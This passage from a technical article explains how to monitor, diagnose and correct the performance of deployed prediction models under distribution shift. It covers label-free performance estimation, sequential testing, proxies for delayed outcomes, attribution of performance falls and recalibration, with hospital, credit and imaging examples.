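| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| All patients who deteriorate | 100 | 70 |

A performance chart would show the PPV falling by half, although the alerts have spared 30 people. If staff ignored the model, the PPV would stay high. Acting on alerts can also inflate measured performance, as when a sepsis alert prompts the tests and antibiotics that make a patient meet the definition of sepsis.

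A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding alerts for a small random group of patients, but that is hard to defend once it has good evidence that the alerts help. Counting every treated patient as a correct alert would reward unnecessary treatment. A more practical check is to have doctors read a sample of records and judge whether each treated patient needed treatment.

### Estimating performance from predicted probabilities

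Several methods estimate performance before any outcomes arrive. The simplest, *average confidence*, estimates accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, by averaging the probabilities that the model gives to its own answers. If a model predicts repayment with a probability of 90%, it should be right nine times out of ten.

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to PPV and sensitivity. Suppose a model flags 100 patients whose predicted risks average 30%, and does not flag another 900, whose risks average 2%. The hospital should expect 30 true cases among the flagged patients and 18 among the rest. The estimated PPV is 30%, and the estimated sensitivity is 30/48, or about 63%. The method also gives a margin of error. If every flagged patient had a risk of exactly 30%, the number of true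 cases among them would be between about 21 and 39 in 95% of such batches.

The estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the *current* data. Let S be the predicted probability. Calibration means that P(Y=1|S=s) = s for every score s. Since the score alone decides who is flagged,

P(Y=1 | flagged) = average of P(Y=1|S) among flagged cases = average of S among flagged cases

The left side is the PPV, and the right side requires no outcomes.

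If S equals the true P(Y|X) for every case, the model stays calibrated under any covariate shift, because people with the same inputs still have the same risk. But most models are calibrated only on average. Suppose a model assigns a 20% risk to all patients, when the true risk is 10% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. The model is calibrated if the two groups are the same size. If older patients grow to 80% of the total, the true average risk rises to 26% while the scores stay at 20%.

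Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this by recalibrating on reference cases that they reweight to resemble the recent ones. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If h(x) is the probability it gives that a case is recent, the weight is

w(x) = (number of reference cases / number of recent cases) × h(x) / (1 − h(x))

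In the example, the weights are 0.4 for younger patients and 1.6 for older ones, and the weighted average risk is the correct 26%. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy cannot exceed the calibration error remaining in the recent data, but a team cannot measure that calibration error without outcomes. Reweighting also fails for kinds of patient absent from the reference, because there are no cases to give more weight to.

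None of this works under concept shift, because the estimate depends only on the inputs and the model. If P(X) stays the same, so does the estimate, even when P(Y|X) changes. Label shift also breaks the method because it changes P(Y|X).

*Thresholded confidence* uses a rule of thumb instead of requiring calibration. Suppose a model classifies 90% of reference images correctly, and its confidence is above 0.72 for 90% of all reference images. If its confidence is above 0.72 for only 81% of the images from a new hospital, the estimated accuracy there is 81%. *Difference of confidences* instead subtracts the fall in average confidence from the reference accuracy. Both methods assume that confidence and accuracy fall together, and concept shift can break this assumption too.

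### How large the errors are

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues tested the calibrated-probability method on eight public datasets, drawing 1,000 batches of 500 cases from both familiar and shifted data. On familiar data, the error in estimated accuracy was below half a percentage point for every dataset. The table shows the errors on shifted data, in percentage points, for five of the datasets.

| Prediction task | True accuracy before shift | True accuracy after shift | Error in estimated accuracy | Error in estimated PPV | Calibration error after shift |
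|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Hospital readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 6.2 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Online tutoring (ASSISTments) | 94.2% | 58.6% | 31.6 | 37.5 | 31.9 |

The method did worst on the tutoring data, where it was most needed. It estimated an accuracy of about 90% when the true figure was 59%. Its errors in estimating accuracy were all smaller than the calibration error, as the theorem requires, but two of its errors in estimating PPV were larger. PPV is calculated only from the flagged cases, so a bound on its error would need the calibration error among those cases alone.

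The published errors also seem to compare averages over all 1,000 batches. One of the errors on familiar data is only 0.01 points, while accuracy in a single batch of 500 moves in steps of 0.2 points. For a hospital that looks at one batch, chance could add an error of up to about two points.

Errors of a similar size appear in medical imaging. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained chest X-ray classifiers on each of three public collections and tested them on the other two. The error in estimated accuracy averaged 0.7 points on images from the original collection and about 5 points on the others. When the researchers changed the share of positive images from its original 38%, every estimation method performed poorly. They also trained a model on images in which white bars usually appeared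 alongside the disease, then tested it on images where that link no longer held. The estimated performance fell, but by less than the actual performance.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, compared methods on 197 shifts in everyday photographs and skin lesion images. For accuracy, the average error was 4.4 points with thresholded confidence and 10.4 with difference of confidences. Setting a separate threshold for each class cut the error of thresholded confidence to 3.5 points, and rescaling the probabilities as well cut it to 2.9. But even with separate settings for each class, the average error across the methods was 15 points for sensitivity and 27 for PPV, which is too large for a hospital to tell a useful alert from a useless one. The classes were very unequal in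 size, as they are in sepsis or fraud.

No method is reliably best. Białek and colleagues, some of whom work for the monitoring software company NannyML, found that their reweighted version beat its competitors on US census data, in 959 combinations of dataset and model. But in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025), Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues found that plain average confidence often beat more complex methods on synthetic data, and that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the case. A team can choose between methods by testing them on its own past data with known outcomes.

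### Checking performance every week

Testing outcomes regularly as they arrive creates the same false-alarm problem as repeatedly testing inputs. With a separate 5% test each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. If each test uses all the results so far, the chance is lower but still about a third. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports simulations in which the false-alarm rate "drastically exceeds" 5% when the tests are not corrected for repetition.

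A *confidence sequence* does for estimates what anytime-valid tests do for alarms. It is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, *all* contain the true value. A simple version starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin for a proportion measured on n cases with an error chance of a:

margin = √(ln(2/a) / 2n)

The team then divides its 5% among the weeks, using a = 0.05 / (k(k+1)) in week k. This gives 2.5% in the first week, 0.8% in the second and 0.4% in the third, and the total never exceeds 5%. With 100 reviewed alerts a week, the margin for the PPV after ten weeks is 6.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for an interval that is valid only at week ten. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) uses a more refined method, called stitching, for the same purpose.

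The protection slows detection. Suppose the PPV must be at least 20% but has been 10% since monitoring began. If the observed share is also 10%, the ordinary interval falls below 20% after two weeks and the confidence sequence after four.

An average over the model's whole life also reacts slowly to a late failure. After a year at 30%, four weeks at 10% lower the average only to 28.6%. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart reacts faster because it adds up recent shortfalls and returns to zero when performance is good. Suppose the expected PPV is 30%, the hospital counts only the part of each week's shortfall above five points, and it sets the alarm at 15. Weekly results of 28%, 22%, 18% and 19% give running totals of 0, 3, 10 and 16, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* found CUSUM methods best for detecting any fall, and other corrected tests more reliable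 for detecting falls larger than a set tolerance.

Few medical products seem to have such a plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included one. The review covered gaps in reporting, so some companies may have plans they did not publish.

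Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They propose testing first whether the data have changed and then whether performance has fallen. The performance test can check either whether the fall exceeds a tolerance or whether performance is now below a fixed minimum. These criteria can give different results if, for example, accuracy falls from 92% to 86%, which exceeds a tolerance of five points but leaves accuracy above a minimum of 80%.

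They prefer such tests to continually updated models, which need frequent outcomes and are hard to audit. They also argue that a Bayesian method for dating a change depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. The case for known error rates is strong, but the proposal has two weaknesses. If outcomes are scarce and the first stage tests only inputs, concept shift will never trigger the second stage. The tests also count performance as acceptable until the data show otherwise. With a required accuracy of 90% and only 50 known outcomes, a 5% test would miss a true fall to 80% about 44% of the time. A hospital should therefore not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a model still works. It could instead require the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy to stay above the minimum.

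### Seven proxies for delayed outcomes

A proxy is something a team can observe now that may indicate how the model is performing. Solozobov describes seven kinds for use before outcomes arrive.

| Proxy | What the team watches | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Changes in the model's outputs, for example by PSI | Concept shift that leaves scores unchanged |
| Inputs | Changes in the data the model receives | Concept shift, and harmless changes that raise alarms |
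| Uncertainty | Confidence and estimated accuracy | Confident errors |
| Disagreement | Cases where a second model gives another answer | Errors that both models make |
| Operations | Complaints, overrides and manual reviews | Changes in staffing or policy that look the same |
| Early outcomes | Results so far, scaled up using past patterns | Changes in how quickly outcomes appear |
| Substitute outcomes | Rule-based flags or alerts from card networks | Errors in the substitute, and criminals who learn to avoid it |

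Early outcomes are probably the most useful of these to a lender, because they can reveal concept shift. Suppose 30% of a bank's 12-month defaults usually appear by the fourth month. If 60 of 10,000 new loans have defaulted by then, the bank can forecast 200 defaults, or 2%. In a recession, the early count would rise even if applicants' records looked normal. But if the bank lets struggling customers postpone payments, defaults will appear later than usual and the forecast will be too low.

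The second model for the disagreement proxy can be a general-purpose one. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the predictions of a broadly trained model with those of the deployed model, then measures how far the deployed model's predictions differ from the combination. It reports substantial improvements over earlier estimates.

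Solozobov tested only the first three proxies, on 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The first month served as the reference for five later ones. The proxies detected noise added to the inputs in all five months, whether or not the fraud labels were also altered. When Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate but left the inputs unchanged, the proxies did not detect this in any month.

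That last result was certain in advance, because the monitors received the same data as in the test without any shift. The detection rate of 100% is also weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in ordinary use. Solozobov counted a detection when the signal differed from the signal for the same month without the added noise, a comparison no bank can make. The noise was also so strong that it raised the PSI of the inputs to more than 50 times the usual alarm level of 0.25.

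The test still shows that an alarm can be a poor measure of harm. F1, a combined measure of sensitivity and PPV, was 0.142 in the last month without any shift. The noise that set off the proxies lowered it only to 0.123, while the relabelling that they did not detect lowered it to 0.008.

Solozobov concludes that banks need regular checks against true outcomes and suggests intervals of less than about 30 days. The need for checks follows from the blind spot, but the suggested interval depends on an assumed rate at which evidence goes out of date, so each bank should set its own interval.

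### Paying for a sample of true outcomes

A team can often determine the correct answers for a small random sample of cases. For example, radiologists can read 200 X-rays, or doctors can review 200 patient records. At ten minutes each, 200 cases take about 33 hours. If a model's accuracy is 85%, a sample of that size estimates it with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points and a typical error of about two.

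Sampled review compares well with estimates made without outcomes. About 30 randomly chosen images would give a typical error of five points, the same as the average for those estimates in the chest X-ray tests at other sites. About 95 would match the best average error in the tests by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues. Sampled review also works under concept shift, and its margin of error does not depend on calibration. It is therefore the better way to measure performance where an expert can establish the outcome within days. Estimates from probabilities remain useful between reviews because they take almost no effort and can cover every case each hour.

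Random sampling is less efficient for rare outcomes. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a random sample of 200 records will contain about four cases. A hospital can review flagged and unflagged patients separately, but missed cases remain hard to count. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and doctors review 100 flagged and 100 unflagged patients. They find 30 cases among the flagged patients and one among the unflagged, which implies about 300 detected cases and 90 missed ones, a sensitivity of 77%. But one case in 100 is consistent with anything from 2 to 490 missed cases, so the true sensitivity could be between 38% and 99%. The hospital needs to review far more unflagged patients to narrow that range.

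The sample must also be random. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in high-income areas, whose outcomes researchers are more likely to learn because they can attend medical appointments more easily. Their results may not represent everyone else's. The same work combines a small set of known outcomes with predictions for all cases. In its simplest form,

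estimated rate = average prediction for all cases + average (outcome − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the predicted risk averages 5% among all patients and 5.5% in a random sample, and doctors find the outcome in 7.5% of the sample. The predictions were 2 percentage points too low in the sample, so the estimate for all patients is 5% + 2% = 7%. This estimate accounts for the sampled patients being slightly sicker than the hospital's patients as a whole. It improves on the sample alone only if the predictions are informative about the outcomes.

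Armed forces can have analysts label random video frames, including those in which the model found nothing. The analysts would then find some of the vehicles the model missed, which they would overlook if they checked only its detections, although camouflage can fool analysts too.

A bank cannot know today whether a new borrower will default next year, so for recent loans it has to rely on early arrears and on estimates of the model's performance based on its predicted probabilities. These estimates are most credible when the bank knows why its applicants have changed, such as after an advertising campaign aimed at younger people, and has no reason to think that similar applicants' risk of default has changed. In a recession, the bank should give early arrears much more weight.

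A bank can learn about rejected applicants only by lending to some of them. It could lend €1,000 each to 500 applicants chosen at random from those just below its cut-off. If 10% defaulted and the bank lost 60% of each defaulted loan, it would lose about €30,000, partly offset by interest from the other loans. A year later, it would know the group's default rate to within about three percentage points.

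## Finding the cause of a fall in performance and correcting for it

How to fix a failing model depends on why it is failing. If a lender's applicants now come more often from a group whose defaults its model has always predicted poorly, the lender may be able to correct for the new mix using old data. If similar applicants now default for new reasons, old data are a poor guide to who will default. If the income field has stopped arriving, the lender may only need to restore it, without changing the model.

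### Checks to make first

A fall in a small sample may be due to chance. Many banks track discrimination with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which here is the largest gap between the score distributions of borrowers who default and borrowers who repay, so a higher value is better. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes that a bank resample its old and new borrowers many times and recalculate the change in KS each time to get a 95% interval. With a limit of −20%, the bank looks for a cause only if the whole interval lies below the limit. In one simulated case KS fell by 20.5%, but the interval extended above the limit, so under the rule the bank would monitor the model more closely instead of investigating. The rule suits a formal review, but checking a data feed takes so little effort that a bank shouldn't wait for the rule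 before doing it.

The team should establish as precisely as possible when performance fell and look for anything else that changed then, such as a software update, a new laboratory machine or a new definition of default. It should then compare missing values, units and how often each code appears before and after that date, and trace a few recent cases back to the original records.

A change in what a code covers can be harder to notice than missing data. Butler and colleagues point out that COVID-19 had no ICD-10 code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model that predicts death from pneumonia would have received some COVID-19 cases coded as pneumonia.

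Better tests can make a model less accurate even when patients' health has not changed. When more sensitive scans find small secondary tumours that older scans would have missed, doctors move some patients from an early cancer stage to a late one. These patients are sicker than the average early-stage patient but healthier than the average late-stage one, so average survival improves in both stages. A model that uses stage as an input and was trained before the scans improved will then overstate the risk in both.

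Recalibrating a model to compensate for a fault creates a second fault, which remains after the first is repaired. Suppose a broken data feed doubles the odds of every prediction, and a hospital recalibrates the model to halve them. Once a technician repairs the feed, the model will predict a risk of 11% for a patient whose true risk is 20%.

### Splitting the fall between mix and relation

Suppose a lender moves a default-prediction model from a source portfolio, where 80% of borrowers are salaried and 20% work informally, to a target portfolio, where 40% are salaried and 60% work informally. The model misclassifies 5% of salaried and 15% of informal borrowers in the source portfolio, and 6% and 20% in the target portfolio. The table gives the total error rate for each combination of borrower mix and group error rates.

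| | Source error rates (5% and 15%) | Target error rates (6% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source mix (80/20) | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Target mix (40/60) | 11.0% | 14.4% |

The overall error rate rises by 7.4 points, from 7% to 14.4%. If the lender changes the mix of groups first, the error rate rises to 11%, so the mix accounts for 4.0 points and the change in group error rates accounts for the other 3.4. If the lender changes the group error rates first, they account for 1.8 points and the mix accounts for 5.6.

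Both orders are valid. Their answers differ by 1.6 points because the two causes act together. The target has more informal borrowers, and the model also does worse on each of them. Averaging the two orders attributes 4.8 points to the mix and 2.6 to the relation.

The second part reflects a changed relation only if the two groups capture everything relevant about the borrowers. If most informal borrowers at the source were taxi drivers and most at the target are street traders, the rise from 15% to 20% could come from a change of mix within the group.

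### Shapley attribution

The same averaging works for any number of causes. It gives each cause its *Shapley value*, an idea from 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members:

share of cause d = average, over all orders, of (error just after d changes − error just before)

Three causes can change in six orders. The calculation needs the error rate for every combination of the causes' old and new states. There are eight combinations for three causes and 1,024 for ten, so problems with many causes require approximation.

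*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) used Shapley values to explain a change in the data. In *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), Zhang, Singh and colleagues used them to explain a change in performance, which can differ because a large shift in an input may hardly affect a model. Their method gives each distribution a share of the change in performance. The shares add up to the total change, a distribution that stays the same gets zero, and a shift that helps the model gets the opposite sign from one that harms it.

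Most of the combinations never occur in real data, so the method estimates them by reweighting cases from the source. Reweighting again fails for kinds of cases that are missing from the source.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict death in intensive care at four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, rose by 0.0366, and their method attributed 29.5% of that rise to age. Training on additional older Midwestern patients then cut the rise by 36.6%, which worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients or on both groups merged. The method found a cause that the researchers had introduced themselves, which is easier than finding an unsuspected one.

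### Comparing only what the sites share

If some kinds of borrower exist only at the target, nobody can tell whether their relation to default has changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares the relation only on cases common to both sites. The method weights each kind of case in proportion to p × q / (p + q), where p and q are its shares at the source and the target. In the lending example, the formula gives 0.267 for salaried borrowers and 0.15 for informal ones, so the shared mix is 64% salaried and 36% informal.

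| Mix | Group error rates | Total error | Change | What a large change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 7.0% | | |
| Shared | Source | 8.6% | +1.6 | More of the hard but familiar cases, so reweight the old data |
| Shared | Target | 11.0% | +2.4 | A changed relation, so collect new outcomes or find a missing input |
| Target | Target | 14.4% | +3.4 | Cases that were rare at the source, so collect examples of them |

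The two changes in mix add up to 5.0 points, close to the Shapley figure of 4.8. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the two is partly arbitrary. Their method needs some outcomes from the target, but fewer than training a new model would. In their example, a model that predicts employment is right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where there are enough known outcomes to test a model but not to train one.

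### Causal diagrams

These calculations depend on assumptions about what causes what. Zhang and colleagues give a case in which a model's error rises by the same amount whether X causes Y and the distribution of X has changed, or Y causes X and the distribution of Y has changed. Analysts generally can't determine the direction of causation from data alone, so someone who knows the hospital or the loan book has to supply it.

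A causal diagram has a circle for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Butler and colleagues add a square for whatever differs between sites, with arrows to the variables it affects directly. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether dementia will become severe within two years. Its inputs are a blood marker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced and others prescribe it at the first signs, so the diagram has an arrow from the clinic's policy to the prescription. A model trained at the first kind of clinic would associate a prescription with imminent severe dementia, and would overstate the risk for patients who take donepezil at the second kind. A developer who draws the arrow can test a version of the model without the prescription input before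 the model is used at another clinic.

A diagram can also separate causes that look the same in the data. P(Y|X) may change because the disease or its treatment has changed, because an unrecorded common cause of X and Y has become more frequent, or because different people now enter the records. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) looks for variables that have changed although their direct causes have not. If blood pressure readings jump while patients' ages, diagnoses and drugs stay the same, staff should check the monitors before the patients.

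Butler and colleagues concede that diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some influences, such as professional norms, may be impossible to draw.

### Identifying the kind of shift without outcomes

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) try to identify the kind of shift from images alone. They first estimate how common the disease has become, assuming that only its frequency has changed. They then resample the reference images to match that frequency and test whether the new images still look different, which would mean that something else has changed too.

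With 500 chest, breast or eye images, the method correctly identified 85% of changes in disease frequency and 89% of changes in equipment or image source. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of the changes in frequency. Covariate and label shift can still be indistinguishable without outcomes. The method could separate them here because the covariate shifts involved scanners, image sources or the patients' sex, which leave traces in an image that disease does not. It has no category for concept shift, so it could give a misleading answer if the relationship between images and disease had changed.

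### Which cause is more common?

The WhyShift benchmark offers the broadest evidence for tabular data, the form that most credit and hospital records take. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the method of Cai and colleagues to their main examples, US census data and traffic data.

| Prediction task and move | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
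|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

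Most falls in accuracy were mainly due to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, though the paper gives two figures for the share. Where accuracy fell by more than eight points, the changed relation explained over half of the fall in 87.2% of cases. The introduction puts the share of falls mainly due to a changed relation at 80%. Both passages refer to 169 pairs of places or years, but no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%, so that figure probably covers only some of the pairs.

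Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the reason. A census record leaves out much that affects a person's income, such as the local economy, and these missing factors differ between places. An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. A second test by Zhang and colleagues, on tissue images from five hospitals, is consistent with this. The method attributed most of the fall in tumour detection to changes in the images and little to a change in the relation between image and label.

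None of the WhyShift data come from banks or hospitals, and its creators chose the main examples to cover a wide range of shifts. But lenders and doctors also work with incomplete records, so they should not assume that covariate shift explains a fall in performance. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the expanded version of the same work, covers 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changed relations were still the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed to withstand shift did no better than ordinary ones.

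WhyShift can also find where the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed most. It fits one model to each site's data, giving more weight to the kinds of cases found at both sites, and uses a small decision tree to describe where the two models' predictions differ. Between California and Puerto Rico, predictions of income differed most for graduates in business and education jobs. A team with money to collect a few hundred new outcomes could collect them from that group.

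### Two credit studies from 2026

Once Wang's bank confirms a fall in KS, it looks for causes in a fixed order. It first removes products that exist in only one of the two periods and reweights the earlier borrowers to match the later product mix. If that doesn't explain the fall, it reweights them again to match the later inputs. It treats any fall still unexplained as a problem with the model.

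| Simulated change | Old KS | New KS | Old KS after reweighting | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk group grows from 35% to 75% of borrowers | 51.3% | 21.5% | 20.7% | Covariate shift |
| Scores separate good and bad borrowers less well | 74.6% | 27.3% | 75.4% | Model problem |

In a third simulation, the mix of two products changed from 70:30 to 30:70. KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, and reweighting for the product mix removed almost all of the fall.

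The simulations are much simpler than a real portfolio, where several causes act at once. Because the procedure always changes the mix before the relation, it would attribute 4.0 points to the mix in the lending example, never the 5.6 that the opposite order would give. In the second row of the table, the inputs were identical by design, yet a classifier distinguished old borrowers from new ones with an AUROC of 0.644, where 0.5 would be expected. A bank should test that classifier on borrowers it was not trained on. A fall explained by covariate shift can still be harmful, since a KS of 21.5% is poor separation among the borrowers the bank now has.

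*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of model on 2013 loans from the American lender LendingClub and tested them on its 2016 loans. The recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, but the models ranked borrowers slightly better than before. Models trained on 2016 loans scored only 0.008 to 0.016 higher in AUROC on the same test loans, so retraining would have improved the ranking very little.

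The predicted probabilities of default were much too low. The average gap between predicted and observed default rates was 7 to 8 percentage points, and adding one constant to every prediction's log-odds removed 64% to 93% of that gap. The researchers chose the constant using the 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when it granted the loans.

The cause of even this clear pattern is uncertain. A recorded default is only a proxy for a borrower's risk, and the dataset leaves out loans that were still being repaid. Because a loan can default long before it would have been fully repaid, recent years may contain too many defaults. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check whether this happened because the data don't include the length of each loan. If it did, raising every prediction would make the model worse for new applicants.

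They also introduced artificial changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes to check whether their tests would detect them. The tests responded clearly only to the strongest change, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for one kind of model. They could therefore have missed a smaller concept shift.

### Corrections that leave the model in place

The next table lists corrections from least to most demanding. The last row covers causes that none of them can fix.

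| Cause | Correction | Main assumption | What the site must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many or too few alerts | New threshold | The model still ranks cases well | Some outcomes |
| Probabilities too high, too low or too extreme | Recalibration | Cases with the same old score have the same new risk | Several hundred outcomes or more |
| Label shift | Label-shift correction | Cases with and without the outcome look as they did before | The new frequency of the outcome |
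| Covariate shift | Importance weighting | Similar cases have the same risk as before | Inputs, without outcomes |
| A changed relation that alters the ranking | New inputs or retraining | The new outcomes represent future cases | Many outcomes |

A site can choose a new threshold t from its own data and flag each case whose score is at least t. For example, t could be the highest value at which the model still catches 60% of true cases. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is t = w / (1 + w), where w is the relative harm of a false alert, as in net benefit. If staff accept ten false alerts for each true one, t is about 9%. A new threshold would probably have restored much of the X-ray network's lost sensitivity for oedema at Stanford, since the network still ranked those images well. Changing the threshold leaves the probabilities wrong, which matters to a lender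 that uses them to set interest rates.

**Recalibration.** This adjusts the intercept a and the slope b of the log-odds:

logit(s′) = a + b × logit(s), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

When b = 1, the intercept a multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same factor. A slope b below 1 makes predictions less extreme. For example, a = 0 and b = 0.5 turn 80% into 67% and 20% into 33%. The site estimates both numbers by logistic regression on its own outcomes. A small site should usually adjust only the intercept, because the slope takes far more data to estimate, as the COVID-19 calculations by Riley and colleagues showed. Recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change the ranking of predictions, so it can't improve AUROC.

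A bank may know its expected default rate but not which borrowers will default. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, shows that many different adjustments to a model's predicted probabilities make their average match the expected rate. One of the proposed solutions sets two parameters so that the average matches and the AUROC implied by the new probabilities equals the AUROC in training. This is reasonable when the bank has no sign of change in the model's ability to separate borrowers who default from those who don't, but not when the bank is investigating a fall in that ability.

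**Label-shift correction.** If the outcome had a frequency of p at the source and has a frequency of q at the target, the corrected probability is

s′ = (q/p) × s / [(q/p) × s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) × (1 − s)]

In the earlier sepsis example, where the frequency falls from 7% to 2%, this turns a prediction of 30% into 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.738), or about 10%. The ranking of patients stays the same, so a hospital that only needs alerts could keep the original scores and flag patients who score above 29%, which now corresponds to a risk of 10%.

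If the hospital doesn't know q, it can estimate it from the share of patients the model flags:

q = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and it flags 11% of patients, the estimated frequency of sepsis is (0.11 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 2%. If new monitors then raise the false-positive rate to 12% while the true frequency stays at 2%, the model flags about 13% of patients, and the formula, which still uses the old rate, gives 5.9%. A review of a few hundred random records would help to expose an error of that size.

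**Importance weighting.** Each source case gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) measure how common such cases are at the source and the target. The team can use the weighted cases to choose a threshold or recalibrate without touching the model. Using them to fit the model again is a form of retraining.

In the lending example, salaried borrowers get a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and informal ones get 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The weighted error rate is 11%, which is what the rate would be if only the mix of borrowers had changed. The true rate is 14.4% because the relation changed too, and weighting can't account for that.

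Uneven weights also waste data. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For 1,000 source borrowers, 800 with a weight of 0.5 and 200 with a weight of 3, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. If only ten of the 1,000 had been informal, each of them would need a weight of 60. Those ten people would then supply 60% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would fall to about 28. Capping the weights at 10 raises it to about 215, but informal borrowers then make up 20% of the weighted sample instead of 60%, so the lender gets a more stable estimate for the wrong mix of borrowers.

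### The harm of a wrong match

Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a label-shift correction can badly damage calibration when the cause is covariate shift. Suppose a model correctly gives younger patients a 2% risk of an outcome and older patients a 10% risk. At the first hospital, half the patients are older, so 6% of all patients have the outcome. At the second, 90% are older, and 9.2% have the outcome. The model's predictions are still correct for both age groups and need no correction. If a team sees only the rise from 6% to 9.2% and applies the label-shift formula, it will raise the predicted risk to 15% for older patients and 3.1% for younger ones. The average prediction becomes 13.8%, which is 1.5 times the true rate.

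Comparing the average prediction at the new site with the outcome's frequency there would catch this mistake. After a valid label-shift correction, the two should be equal, apart from chance, but here they differ by 4.6 points.

The same check fails in an artificial credit example from Tasche, where the default rate rises from 1% to 5% and borrowers move between rating grades in a way that label shift can't explain. The label-shift formula gives an average default probability of 6.0% instead of 5%. It also raises the implied AUROC from 0.802 to 0.930, as if the model had become much better at telling borrowers who will default from those who won't.

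Overstating how well a model separates safe borrowers from risky ones could leave a bank with too little capital. Under the Basel rules, each further increase in the probability of default adds less to the capital charge, so a portfolio with widely spread probabilities needs less capital than one with the same average probability but a narrower spread. Tasche used the square root of each probability as a stand-in for such a charge. The average of these square roots was 0.160 with the label-shift formula and about 0.19 with most of the methods that kept AUROC unchanged.

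The failure of recalibration is harder to notice when the ranking of cases by risk has changed. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for every borrower in two equally large groups, but a factory closure has raised the true risk to 15% in one group and new jobs have lowered it to 5% in the other. The average is still 10%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. No threshold or adjustment of the old score can separate the groups, because every borrower in them has the same score. The lender needs an input that distinguishes them, such as the borrower's employer, and enough recent outcomes to learn how that input now relates to risk.

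## Retraining for one site or training one model for many

When adjusting a model's scores cannot fix it, a team has to retrain it and decide whose data to use. A model trained on one hospital's records fits that hospital's equipment, habits and definitions, but the hospital may have few patients with the outcome. Pooling records from many hospitals provides more cases, but the model then learns an average that may be wrong for each hospital.

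Suppose a hospital wants to know how often patients with a certain set of readings develop sepsis. The true rate is 20% at this hospital and 14% at other hospitals, which treat such patients earlier. An estimate from n local patients has a typical error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), or 4 percentage points for 100 patients. An estimate from many thousands of outside patients would be almost exactly 14%, which is 6 points too low for this hospital, and adding more outside patients would not reduce that error.

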